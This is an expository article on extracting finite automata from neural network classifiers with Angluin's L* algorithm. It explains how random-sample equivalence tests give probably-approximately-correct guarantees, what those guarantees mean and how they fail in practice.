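# Sampling-based equivalence tests for extracting automata from neural networks

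## Learning an automaton by asking a network questions

Automaton extraction means finding a small, readable finite automaton that classifies strings of symbols the same way as a trained neural network. The network takes in a sequence, such as a log of events, and returns yes or no, but its answer depends on a large number of numerical weights. A finite automaton uses only a short list of states and a table of moves between them, so a person can draw it on paper and existing verification software can analyse it. If the two agree on every string, anything proved about the strings the automaton accepts also holds for the strings the network accepts.

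One family of extraction methods treats the network as a black box. These methods run the network on chosen strings, build a candidate automaton from its classifications, and then check whether the automaton matches the network. The check is the hard part because nobody can run a network on every string, and no algorithm can decide exactly whether the two match for general recurrent networks. Practitioners therefore often test the candidate on a random sample of strings. Passing this test provides a mathematical guarantee, but one that is weaker than an exact match and easy to misread.

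### Strings, automata and networks

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet. The sequence can be empty, and the empty string is written λ. A language is a set of strings. For example, the language (ab)* over the alphabet {a, b} consists of the strings formed by repeating ab zero or more times, such as λ, ab and abab.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. Its transition function gives the next state for each state and symbol. The DFA reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. A DFA for (ab)* needs three states. State 0 is the start state and the only accepting one. The symbol a leads from state 0 to state 1, and b leads from state 1 back to state 0. Every other move leads to state 2, which the DFA can never leave. A language is regular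 if some DFA accepts exactly its strings.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem as a starting point. Two strings are equivalent for a language if, whatever string is appended to both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. The theorem states that a language is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and that its smallest DFA then has one state per class. The language (ab)* has three classes: strings in the language, such as abab; strings that lack only a final b, such as aba; and strings that no continuation can bring into the language, such as b.

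A recurrent neural network (RNN) also reads a string symbol by symbol, but it keeps its memory in a state vector, a list of numbers. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) call such a network together with a yes/no classifier an RNN-acceptor. One of its two functions takes the current vector and the next symbol and returns a new vector, and the other maps a vector to accept or reject. This is close to the definition of a DFA, except that the vector can take an enormous number of values, or infinitely many in idealised arithmetic.

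Extraction involves three languages that are often confused. U is the language the network was meant to learn, the trained network N accepts a second, and the extracted automaton A accepts a third. Training should bring N close to U, whereas extraction should bring A close to N, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks with 100% accuracy on their training and test sets and found that some of the networks had still not learned the intended language. In *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr (2019) trained an LSTM, a common type of RNN, on 160,000 strings of up to ten symbols labelled by a known DFA. On fresh random strings, the network disagreed with that DFA about 43% of the time. A good extraction from this network has to reproduce its mistakes, so an automaton that perfectly matched U, here the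 DFA's language, would describe the network badly.

Mayr gives several reasons for extracting an automaton from a network instead of fitting one directly to the training data. Finding the smallest DFA consistent with a given set of labelled strings is NP-complete, LSTMs generalise better from examples, and the training data may no longer be available. A network will classify any string it is given, which makes a much more efficient kind of learning possible.

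### The L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a DFA from two kinds of question about an unknown language. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes a DFA and asks whether that DFA accepts exactly the strings in the language. If it does not, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a string the DFA classifies incorrectly. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) also studies other kinds, such as subset and disjointness queries, but L* needs only these two. In extraction, the unknown language is the language of the network N.

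L* records the results of its membership queries in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a prefix and each column with a suffix. The cell holds 1 if the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. The upper part of the table holds prefixes that may become states, and the lower part holds their extensions by one symbol, which supply the transitions. Two prefixes with different rows must belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, because some suffix separates them. Prefixes with equal rows may still belong to different classes, since the table may not include a suffix that separates them.

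Before L* can build an automaton, the table needs two properties.

- It must be closed: every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Where this fails, some transition leads to a state that the table does not yet have. L* moves the offending string to the upper part and adds its one-symbol extensions below.
- It must be consistent: if two strings in the upper part have equal rows, their extensions by the same symbol have equal rows too. Where this fails, the two strings only looked alike. L* adds a column that tells them apart, made of the symbol in question followed by the ending on which the extensions differ.

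L* then builds an automaton from the table. Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state, and the row of λ is the start state. A state accepts if its row has a 1 in the column for λ. The symbol x leads from the row of a string s to the row of sx. L* submits this automaton as an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to the upper part, fills the new cells by membership queries, repairs the table, and builds and submits a new automaton.

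### A run on (ab)*

Mayr works through a small example with the target (ab)*. The table starts with λ in the upper part, a and b in the lower part, and λ as the only column. The string λ belongs to the language while a and b do not, so the rows are 1, 0 and 0. This table is not closed, because the row 0 occurs only in the lower part. L* therefore moves a to the upper part and adds aa (row 0) and ab (row 1) to the lower part.

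Now the table is closed and consistent, and it yields a DFA with two states. The start state accepts, and either symbol leads from it to a rejecting state. From there a stays put and b leads back to the start. This hypothesis handles ab correctly, but it treats an opening b just like an opening a and therefore accepts bb. The target does not contain bb, so the hypothesis fails and bb comes back as the counterexample. (It is the shortest of infinitely many; aab would have served as well.)

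L* adds b and bb to the upper part and their missing extensions to the lower part. With λ as the only column, a and b have the same row, 0. Yet appending b to each gives ab, which belongs to the language, and bb, which does not. The table is inconsistent, and L* repairs it with a new column for the ending b:

| Part of the table | Beginning | Ending λ | Ending b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | λ | 1 | 0 |
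| Upper | a | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | b | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | bb | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | aa | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | ab | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | ba | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | bba | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | bbb | 0 | 0 |

The upper part has three distinct rows, which are the three states of the correct DFA. The second equivalence query succeeds and L* stops. L* needed the classifications of only 14 different strings, none longer than four symbols, to obtain a machine that is correct for strings of every length. The equivalence query was needed to establish this, because the answers to the membership queries had also fit the wrong two-state machine until bb turned up.

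### What L* guarantees

If the target language is regular and every membership and equivalence query receives a truthful answer, L* stops after finitely many steps and returns the minimal DFA for the target, which is unique up to the names of its states. Distinct rows correspond to distinct Myhill–Nerode classes, so no hypothesis has more states than the minimal DFA. Each counterexample forces at least one new state once L* has processed it, so L* can receive only finitely many counterexamples.

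L* also needs few queries. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* analyse a variant that uses counterexamples more sparingly. It needs at most m equivalence queries and about m log n + m²(1 + k) membership queries, where m is the number of states in the minimal DFA, n is the length of the longest counterexample and k is the size of the alphabet. The logarithm comes from a binary search for the place where the hypothesis goes wrong. In the run above, the wrong hypothesis moves on the first b of bb to the state that the string a represents. If that move were right, replacing that b with an a would not change whether the string is in the language. But ab is in the language and bb is not, so a and b need separate states, which the suffix b distinguishes.

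Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, proved the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their proof applies to the running code and separates the assumptions needed for each part of the theorem. If the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* stops and returns a DFA no larger than the minimal one. Guaranteeing that this DFA is correct also requires a perfect equivalence oracle, one that never approves a wrong hypothesis. So when the target is regular and an imperfect oracle lets L* stop too early, the wrong automaton always has too few states, because it has merged situations that the target keeps apart, as the first hypothesis for (ab)* did. Anyone who runs the Lean code must also supply a proof that the target language is regular, and for a trained network nobody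 usually has one.

### Why exact comparison with a network is out of reach

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string and reading its output. Equivalence queries are harder, most obviously because there are infinitely many strings. Testing a finite number of them can refute a hypothesis, by finding a single disagreement, but can't confirm it.

An algorithm can decide exactly, in polynomial time, whether two DFAs are equivalent, even though there are infinitely many strings on which they could differ. It runs both machines side by side and tracks the pair of states they have reached. If one machine has p states and the other has q, there are at most pq pairs, so machines that disagree anywhere must disagree on some string of length less than pq. Checking every reachable pair therefore shows whether the machines are equivalent. This works because both machines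 have finitely many states and the algorithm can inspect them.

A network, however, may not be equivalent to any DFA, in which case, as Mayr points out, L* may run forever, with a new counterexample refuting each hypothesis. For some classes of network, no algorithm can decide equivalence. The result most directly relevant to acceptors appears in Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*. For RNNs that classify strings and use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the emptiness problem (whether the network accepts any string) is undecidable. Emptiness is equivalence with the one-state DFA that rejects every string, so an algorithm that answered every equivalence query would also decide emptiness.

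Related results concern RNN language models, which assign each string a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that equivalence of two such models is undecidable when they have a single ReLU layer and rational weights. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves the same for one such model and a probabilistic DFA, which attaches probabilities to its transitions.

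The proof in Marzouk's thesis starts with any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and builds an RNN that simulates it over an alphabet with the single symbol a, one step for each symbol read. One neuron stays at 0 until the simulated machine halts. As long as it is 0, the network gives equal probability to another a and to the end of the string, so a string of n a's has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A probabilistic DFA with a single state assigns exactly these weights. The RNN and this DFA are equivalent if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

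The construction also applies to RNNs that stop computing at the last input symbol, as Chen and colleagues stress that networks used in practice do. Siegelmann and Sontag's classic proof that RNNs can simulate any Turing machine gives the network extra computing time after it has read its input. Equivalence concerns all strings, so longer strings can provide that time instead. Limiting the length of the strings does not help much. For the same class of language models, Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that deciding equivalence with a probabilistic DFA on strings up to a given length is EXP-hard, which rules out any algorithm that is fast in all cases.

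All these undecidability proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds numbers. Papers have long disagreed about whether RNNs are as powerful as Turing machines or recognise only regular languages, and *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) traces this disagreement to the arithmetic each result assumes. If the numbers in the network can take only finitely many values, the network is a finite machine, and equivalence with a DFA becomes decidable in principle.

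In practice this helps very little. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) states that an RNN with D numbers in its state vector, each stored in k bits, corresponds to an automaton with 2^(kD) states. For a modest network with 100 numbers of 32 bits each, that is 2³²⁰⁰ states, a number with 964 digits. The side-by-side comparison that works well for two small DFAs would have to search a space of that size. The guarantee that L* will eventually stop helps just as little when this is the only known upper bound on the number of states.

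Weiss and colleagues called the equivalence query "likely to be intractable" and replaced it with an approximate search through the network's state vectors. Angluin had already proposed a simpler substitute for cases where no exact comparison is available. The learner tests the hypothesis on random strings, using only membership queries, and accepts it if none of the strings is a counterexample.

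## Angluin's replacement of the equivalence query by random strings

Angluin proposed this substitute in 1987, in the paper that introduced L*, and in 1988 extended it to any learner that relies on equivalence queries. The 1988 extension was meant for learning from human experts, who can usually judge a single case but may be unable to confirm a complete written definition. Angluin uses the example of poker, where anyone who knows the rules can tell which of two hands wins, but checking a proposed definition of "beats" against every possible pair of hands takes much more work. Similarly, a trained network classifies any string it is given but does not indicate whether a proposed automaton is correct.

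Knobe and Knobe's 1976 method for learning context-free grammars, which Angluin cites, had already tested hypotheses on random examples. When she replaces the equivalence query, Angluin sets the number of examples so that the learner meets a criterion of success Leslie Valiant published in 1984.

### Valiant's criterion

Let D be a probability distribution over all strings. The error of an automaton A is the probability that a string drawn from D falls in the disagreement set, where A and the network N give different answers. There are only countably many strings, so this probability is a sum:

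error(A) = the sum of D(x) over all strings x on which A and N disagree.

A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, it returns an automaton with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The error tolerance ε says how wrong an acceptable automaton may be. The failure probability δ says how often the learner may return an unacceptable one if someone runs it again and again with fresh random strings. Valiant's criterion requires this for every distribution D, and the learner does not need to know D. It only needs a way to draw strings from it. (What the result is worth in practice depends heavily on which D that is.)

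In the run of L* on (ab)*, for example, the first hypothesis had two states and wrongly accepted bb. Suppose D builds a string by stopping with probability 1/2, adding an a with probability 1/4, or adding a b with probability 1/4 at each step. A string of length n then has probability ½ · (¼)ⁿ. Under this distribution, the target accepts a random string with probability 8/15 and the two-state hypothesis accepts one with probability 3/5. The hypothesis accepts everything the target accepts, so its error is the difference, 1/15 or about 6.7%. The string bb alone contributes 1/32, nearly half of that error.

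Whether this hypothesis is good enough depends on ε. It is acceptable at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.01.

### The test

L* runs unchanged until it has a hypothesis to submit. Let Aᵢ be its i-th hypothesis, counting from 1. The following procedure replaces the equivalence query.

1. Compute rᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) and round it up to a whole number.
2. Draw up to rᵢ strings independently from D, and run both Aᵢ and N on each.
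3. If they disagree on a string, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If they agree on all rᵢ strings, stop and output Aᵢ.

In Valiant's setting, random examples come with labels. Here the network supplies the labels, as Mayr notes, so the whole test consists of membership queries on random strings. It does not use the network's weights or state vectors. This is one reason people still use the formula on newer kinds of networks than those they first applied it to. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) use it unchanged for transformers, though they draw trees instead of strings.

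### Why the guarantee holds

The core of the argument does not depend on automata. Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, explain it with a shipment of goods too large to inspect item by item. An inspector picks items at random and, if all of them are good, reports that at most a fraction ε of the shipment is defective. The report is wrong only if more than a fraction ε is defective and every item picked happened to be good, which becomes less likely as the inspector checks more items.

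For automata, the defective items are the strings in the disagreement set. The proof then takes five steps.

1. Suppose Aᵢ has an error greater than ε. A single string drawn from D misses the disagreement set with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The draws are independent, so all rᵢ strings miss it with probability less than (1 − ε)^rᵢ.
3. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−ε·rᵢ).
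4. The formula for rᵢ makes ε·rᵢ at least ln(1/δ) + i ln 2. Substituting this gives at most δ/2ⁱ.
5. The procedure returns an unacceptable automaton only if, for some i, the hypothesis Aᵢ has an error above ε and still passes its test. The probability that this happens for at least one i is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ.

The second step needs fresh strings for every test, drawn after L* has built the hypothesis Aᵢ. L* builds each hypothesis from earlier counterexamples, so Aᵢ depends on the strings in earlier samples. If the procedure tested Aᵢ on those strings again, any agreement could be due to L* having already corrected its table to fit them.

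The fifth step, in contrast, does not require the tests to be independent. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017), which applies the same conversion to sets of if-then rules, uses a slightly different sum. It adds the chance that the first test misses a faulty hypothesis, the chance that the first test does not miss one but the second does, and so on. This total is a little smaller and still below δ. Both sums cover infinitely many tests, so nobody has to know in advance how many hypotheses L* will go through.

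The approximations increase the number of strings only slightly. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 369 strings for the first test, while the exact expression (1 − ε)^r would require 368.

Papers differ in two conventions. Some count queries from 0 and write i + 1 where the formula above has i. Counting from 0 but keeping the plain i gives the first test the whole of δ, and the sum in the last step comes to 2δ. The meaning of δ also varies. In the shipment argument of Chen and colleagues it stands for the confidence, so their formula contains ln(1/(1 − δ)). Setting δ = 0.05 in that version, as if δ were still the failure probability, would give 75 strings for the first test instead of 369.

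### What the test costs

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, and each test, including the first, adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the sum by ε and rounding up gives 369 strings for the first test, 439 for the second and 993 for the tenth. Ten tests need at most 6,813 strings.

The actual number is usually smaller because a test can stop at the first disagreement. If a hypothesis has an error above 1%, the test finds a disagreement after fewer than 100 strings on average. A run in which nine such hypotheses fail and a tenth passes therefore takes fewer than 1,900 test strings on average. The final test uses more than half of them because it has to run to the end.

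A network that has learned (ab)* perfectly shows the same imbalance on a small scale. The two-state hypothesis has an error of 1/15, so it fails after about 15 random strings on average, and its chance of passing all 369 is about 9 in a trillion. If the counterexample is bb, L* then builds the correct three-state automaton. L* needed only 14 strings to fill its table, but the automaton has to agree with the network on 439 strings before the procedure stops.

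At ε = 0.1, where the two-state hypothesis counts as acceptable, the first test uses 37 strings and accepts the hypothesis about 8% of the time. Otherwise the test finds a disagreement, and L* goes on to find the correct automaton. The result can therefore be more accurate than the tolerance requires, although this is not guaranteed.

The sample size depends much more strongly on ε than on δ. Making ε ten times smaller requires a sample ten times larger. At ε = 0.001, where the test must notice disagreements that occur once in a thousand strings instead of once in a hundred, the first test needs 3,689 strings instead of 369. Reducing δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million, a factor of 50,000, raises the first test only from 369 strings to 1,451, because every additional string multiplies the chance of overlooking a bad hypothesis by at most 1 − ε. At ε = 0.01, about 69 more strings halve that chance,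 however small it already is.

The formula has no other inputs, so the size of a single test does not depend on the number of weights in the network, the size of the alphabet or the number of states in the hypothesis. A larger network still takes longer to classify each string.

### Dividing the failure probability among the tests

The term i ln 2 is there because L* may submit many hypotheses, and each test could wrongly accept one. Suppose every test used the full δ = 0.05, which would take 300 strings at ε = 0.01. A hypothesis with an error of just over 1% would pass such a test about 5% of the time. If L* produced ten such hypotheses, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. With a hundred, it would be above 99%.

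Angluin's solution is to divide δ among the tests, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on. Other divisions work equally well if the parts add up to no more than δ. A test whose share is δᵢ needs (1/ε) ln(1/δᵢ) strings. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018), about learning a restricted class of logical formulas, uses the simpler expression (1/ε)(i + ln(1/δ)) for the i-th test. This is equivalent to dividing by e at each step instead of by 2. The parts then add up to only about 58% of δ, so the tests are larger than they need to be.

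A budget proportional to 1/i² shrinks much more slowly. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the i-th test can have a share of 6/(π²i²). If the user sets a maximum number of tests beforehand, each can have an equal share. The table compares these choices for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The totals are upper limits, reached when every test draws its full sample.

| Share of δ for test i | Strings in test 1 | Strings in test 10 | Strings in test 100 | Total for 10 tests | Total for 100 tests |
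|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2ⁱ (Angluin) | 369 | 993 | 7,232 | 6,813 | about 380,000 |
| 1/eⁱ (Horn envelopes) | 400 | 1,300 | 10,300 | 8,500 | 535,000 |
| 6/(π²i²) | 350 | 810 | 1,271 | 6,519 | about 108,000 |
| 1/100, with at most 100 tests | 761 | 761 | 761 | 7,610 | 76,100 |

The choice of division makes little difference for ten hypotheses. For a hundred, Angluin's division needs more than three times as many samples as the 1/i² division, because the number of samples for the i-th test grows in proportion to i under Angluin's division and only with the logarithm of i under the other. An equal division needs the fewest samples if L* uses all the tests that the user allowed for, but it draws more than necessary if L* stops after three.

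The growth with i also determines how the total number of strings depends on the size of the target. If the network's language is regular and its minimal DFA has n states, L* submits at most n hypotheses, and testing them under Angluin's division takes at most about (1/ε)(n ln(1/δ) + ½n(n + 1) ln 2) strings. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) derives the same quadratic growth for Moore machines, which are automata that attach one of several outputs to each state, but with the number of possible outputs added to the number of states. The quadratic growth comes from how Angluin divides δ and is not inherent to sampling, since the 1/i² division would shrink the quadratic term to one that grows like n ln n.

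### What stays the same in L*

Only the equivalence query changes. Each counterexample is still genuine, because the automaton and the network gave different outputs when run on that string. The test can err only by accepting a wrong hypothesis.

On a regular language, L* therefore still stops with a DFA no larger than the minimal one, but the DFA is only guaranteed to be probably approximately correct (PAC), not an exact match. If the language is not regular and L* never stops, the bound on the failure probability still holds, but L* produces no DFA for it to apply to.

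### Why membership queries are still necessary

Angluin's conversion works for any exact learner that uses equivalence queries. If the learner uses only equivalence queries, the converted learner needs only random labelled strings and no membership queries. However, Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no polynomial-time algorithm can identify every DFA exactly from equivalence queries alone.

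The proof uses counterexamples that are truthful but uninformative. Angluin constructs a large collection of possible target languages. For every DFA of moderate size that a learner might propose, there is a string that almost all of these targets classify differently. An adversary who returns this string eliminates only the few targets that agree with the DFA on it. The fraction eliminated is smaller than one over any polynomial, so after polynomially many queries the learner still has several candidates and no way to choose between them. The result needs no unproven assumption. Angluin points out that it does not settle whether random labelled strings are enough for PAC learning. The adversary picks each string after seeing the hypothesis, whereas D stays fixed throughout.

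In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that an efficient algorithm for learning DFAs from random examples alone would solve certain cryptographic problems that are assumed to be hard, such as breaking the RSA cipher. They hid a decryption rule in an automaton of manageable size. Anyone with the public key can encrypt chosen messages and so produce as many labelled examples of the rule as they like. A learner that could predict the labels of new examples could therefore decrypt messages without the secret key. The result holds even if the learner can express its predictions in some form other than a DFA.

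Membership queries remove this obstacle. In the cryptographic setting, a membership query would require decrypting a ciphertext of one's choice, which an outsider cannot do. But anyone who has a trained network can run it on any string. Extraction is therefore much easier than fitting a DFA to a fixed set of labelled logs, even if the set is large and the network was trained on it.

These hardness results concern the worst case. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) presents a polynomial-time learner for randomly generated automata that uses one label per word. In such automata, if two states that the machine keeps revisiting behave differently, some continuation reveals the difference, and its length grows only logarithmically. The hard cases of Kearns and Valiant are far from random. It is unclear where the languages of trained networks lie between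 these extremes, so it would be risky to give up membership queries because of this result.

Membership queries alone are not sufficient either. Suppose a language contains only one string, a 40-bit password. A DFA with 42 states recognises it, but a learner that can only ask about individual strings may have to try about 1.1 trillion of them. With exact equivalence queries, the learner can find the password in one query by proposing the automaton that rejects everything, because the password is the only possible counterexample.

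More informative answers can also reduce the number of queries. Many programs that read structured input report where an invalid string went wrong, which shows whether it could still be extended into a valid one. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, use this information in a modified L*. They prove that it makes fewer queries than L* whenever the language has "dead" beginnings, which no continuation can make valid. The language (ab)* has many, such as b. But a network that returns only yes or no for a complete string does not provide this information, so L* has to infer from its table that a beginning is dead.

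### Why the conversion does not work in reverse

Turning an exact learner into a PAC learner requires only some random strings. Angluin also showed that a PAC learner cannot in general be turned into an exact one without losing efficiency.

Her example is again a class of passwords. The target language contains a single binary string of length n, and the learner may propose only languages of this form, which excludes the automaton that rejects everything. An exact learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each wrong guess eliminates only itself. Membership queries do not help, since a string that is not the password also eliminates only one candidate.

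PAC learning of the same class is easy. The learner draws (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n ln 2) random strings, which is enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every string with probability above ε/2 appears. If the password is among them, the learner returns it. If not, the learner returns any string that did not appear. Its answer can then disagree with the target only on the true password and the guess. Each has probability at most ε/2, so the error is at most ε.

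For n = 40, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 6,145 random strings, compared with about 1.1 trillion queries for exact learning. The returned language may reject the only string the target accepts and accept one that the target rejects, but it still meets Valiant's criterion.

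## What a passed test asserts

When a hypothesis passes its test, L* stops and the user has an automaton A and two numbers, ε and δ. The network N, the distribution D, ε and δ are fixed before the run, and the random samples drawn during the run determine which automaton it returns. Over all these random draws, the probability of returning an automaton whose error under D exceeds ε is at most δ. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, write this as P[error > ε] < δ, provided that the algorithm terminates.

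For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at most 5% of runs return an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of strings.

### Why δ does not describe one automaton

Setting δ = 0.05 means that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning an automaton whose error exceeds ε. After the run, A and N are fixed and the error of A is either above ε or not, so 95% is not the probability that this particular automaton is acceptable.

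In this example, a network has learned (ab)* perfectly, strings are drawn from the previous section's distribution (stop with probability 1/2, otherwise add a or b), and ε = δ = 0.05. The first hypothesis has two states and an error of 6.7%, above the 5% limit. Its test uses 74 strings and wrongly passes it about 0.6% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, about 994 return the correct three-state DFA and about 6 return the two-state one. The guarantee only limits how often extraction returns an unacceptable automaton, and here that happens much less often than the permitted 5%. It doesn't mean that either automaton has a 95% chance of being acceptable, since the three-state DFA certainly is and the two-state one certainly isn't.

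The misreading is more serious when some runs never finish. If the network's language is regular, L* always stops, so in the long run at most a fraction δ of the returned automata are unacceptable. For other languages, users have to abandon some runs. Suppose 1,000 networks are so complicated that every hypothesis L* reaches before the user gives up has an error above ε. Under the guarantee, on average at most 50 of these runs end with a passed test, but every automaton that passes is unacceptable. To calculate the probability that a particular automaton is acceptable, we would also need to know how often networks of this kind are close to a small DFA.

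Mayr remarks that passing the i-th test gives a confidence of at least 1 − δ/2ⁱ, which is 99.84% for the fifth test with δ = 0.05. This figure applies only to the fifth test. Any of the five tests could have accepted a bad hypothesis, so the confidence to report for the whole run is still 95%.

### Why a small error does not mean the right states

A passed test does not show that A and N are equal. They can disagree on infinitely many inputs even when the error is below ε, and they may also look completely different.

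Suppose the network accepts a string if it contains fewer than ten b's. The smallest DFA for this language has eleven states, because it has to count the b's. L* first queries λ, a and b, all of which the network accepts, and proposes a one-state DFA that accepts everything. Under the same distribution as before, a string contains ten or more b's with probability 1/3¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The one-state DFA therefore passes a test of 369 strings in 99.4% of runs, and a reader of its diagram would wrongly conclude that the network ignores its input.

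With k in place of ten, the correct DFA has k + 1 states and the one-state DFA has an error of 1/3ᵏ. As k grows, the number of missing states grows without limit while the error shrinks towards zero. Equal state counts don't show that two DFAs agree either, since the one-state DFA that accepts everything and the one-state DFA that rejects everything disagree on every string.

For the same reason, different runs on one network can return different automata without contradiction. Two automata that are each within ε of the network can differ from each other on up to 2ε of strings. Mayr ran a state-limited version of L* 20 times on the LSTM that disagreed with its training DFA about 43% of the time. The runs produced six different DFAs with 11 to 13 states, and each had a measured disagreement with the network below 5%.

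### Fidelity and accuracy

The fidelity of A is the probability, under a stated distribution, that A agrees with the network. Passing the test at ε = 0.05 is evidence that fidelity is at least 95%. Accuracy is agreement with the intended language U, which the test does not use.

The two can be linked if the network's own error is known. Whenever A and U classify a string differently, N must differ from at least one of them. Therefore

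P(A ≠ U) ≤ P(A ≠ N) + P(N ≠ U),

as long as all three probabilities use the same D. The same reasoning shows that P(A ≠ U) is at least P(N ≠ U) − P(A ≠ N), so a faithful automaton extracted from a bad network is necessarily a bad description of U.

One of Mayr's experiments used the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender and a receiver label messages and acknowledgements with alternating 0s and 1s. The trained network misclassified 24.7% of test strings. With ε = δ = 0.05, almost all the runs that produced one particular four-state automaton ended with a passed test. If that automaton disagrees with the network on at most 5% of strings, and both figures use the same distribution, it describes the network successfully but misclassifies between 19.7% and 29.7% of strings when judged against the protocol.

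An extracted automaton can also be right about U where the network is wrong. Mayr trained another network on valid sequences of actions in an online shop, and it made one mistake on about 16,000 test sequences. Even so, it accepted an invalid sequence in which the customer puts a product in the cart, empties the cart and then buys. Most of the extracted automata correctly rejected this sequence. That counts as an extraction error because their output differs from the network's, and a user who studied only one of these automata would not learn that the network breaks the shop's rule.

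Mayr's thesis gives two formulas for fidelity and treats them as equal. The correct one is 1 minus the probability of the disagreement set. The other is the probability that both machines accept, which leaves out the strings that both reject. A perfect extraction from a network that has learned (ab)* would score only 8/15 by that formula.

High fidelity can also be nearly uninformative. Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, use random tests to learn if-then rules about which attributes occur together. In their animal data set, a randomly chosen set of attributes is almost always impossible, for instance because it has both two legs and four legs. A trivial rule that excludes nearly every combination is therefore almost always right, and they conclude that ε has to be 0.005 or less to be meaningful. Likewise, if a network accepts only 1% of the strings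 drawn from D, the automaton that rejects everything has a fidelity of 99%. It makes sense to compare any reported fidelity with that of the better of the two one-state automata.

### The premises and how they fail

The guarantee is a theorem, so it holds whenever its four premises hold. In practice, each premise is easy to violate without noticing.

**The test strings are independent draws from D.** Strings that a program generates at random can satisfy this assumption, but strings from real logs often do not, because entries from one user or session resemble each other. Suppose 370 test strings come from 37 sessions, each cut into ten pieces. In the worst case, the hypothesis and the network agree on all ten pieces of a session or disagree on all ten, and the test is only as strong as one with 37 independent strings. A hypothesis with an error of 1% then passes 69% of the time instead of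 2.4%. The strings must also come from D itself, the distribution in the claim.

**The hypothesis was fixed before its sample was drawn.** The strings that L* chooses for its own table therefore do not count as test strings. For example, da Silva and Yovine extract grammars for nested structures, such as matched brackets, and record whether the network accepts any badly nested strings that the learner tries. A single acceptance proves that no grammar of the kind they are learning can match the network. But finding none gives no PAC bound on how often the network accepts such strings, because the learner's progress determined which ones it tried. Da Silva and Yovine point out that estimating that frequency would need a separate sampler with a fixed distribution.

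Reusing one set of test strings for every hypothesis breaks this premise too. A larger sample can fix this if it is big enough to expose every unacceptable DFA that L* might propose. There are at most 10²⁰ · 2¹⁰ ways to fill in the transitions and accepting states of a ten-state DFA over two symbols. Adding up the chance of a false pass over all of them shows that 5,598 strings are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, provided the user set the limit of ten states in advance. Ten fresh tests need a similar number, at most 6,813 strings. Reusing a set of 369 strings carries no such guarantee.

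**The network's answers are fixed.** Angluin warned in 1988 that answers to queries are likely to contain errors in any practical setting, from either a consistent bias in the informant or some random process. In extraction, a consistent bias does no harm, because A should reproduce the network's mistakes too. Random variation is a problem. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware or with the other inputs processed at the same time. A string close to the network's decision threshold may then be accepted once and rejected the next time. A language model that samples its answers at random can vary much more.

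L* has no protection against inconsistent answers. One wrong cell in its table can separate two prefixes that belong together, which creates an unnecessary state. If one answer in a thousand flips at random, even a perfect automaton passes a test of 369 strings only 69% of the time, and one of 993 strings only 37% of the time. Storing and reusing the first answer to each string makes the answers consistent, but the guarantee then applies only to the stored answers, not to what the network returns later. The guarantee also doesn't cover the network if someone retrains or compresses it after the extraction.

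**The failure budget δ covers every test within one run, but it does not extend to other runs.** Repeated runs can give different automata, so a user may want to run the extraction 20 times and keep the most readable result. If each run has the full 5% chance of failure that δ allows, the chance that at least one returns an unacceptable automaton is 64%, and the most readable automaton may well be one with too many states merged. Dividing δ by 20 keeps the chance of any failure across the 20 runs to at most 5%, and adds only about 300 strings to each full test at ε = 0.01.

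### Comparison with an ordinary held-out test

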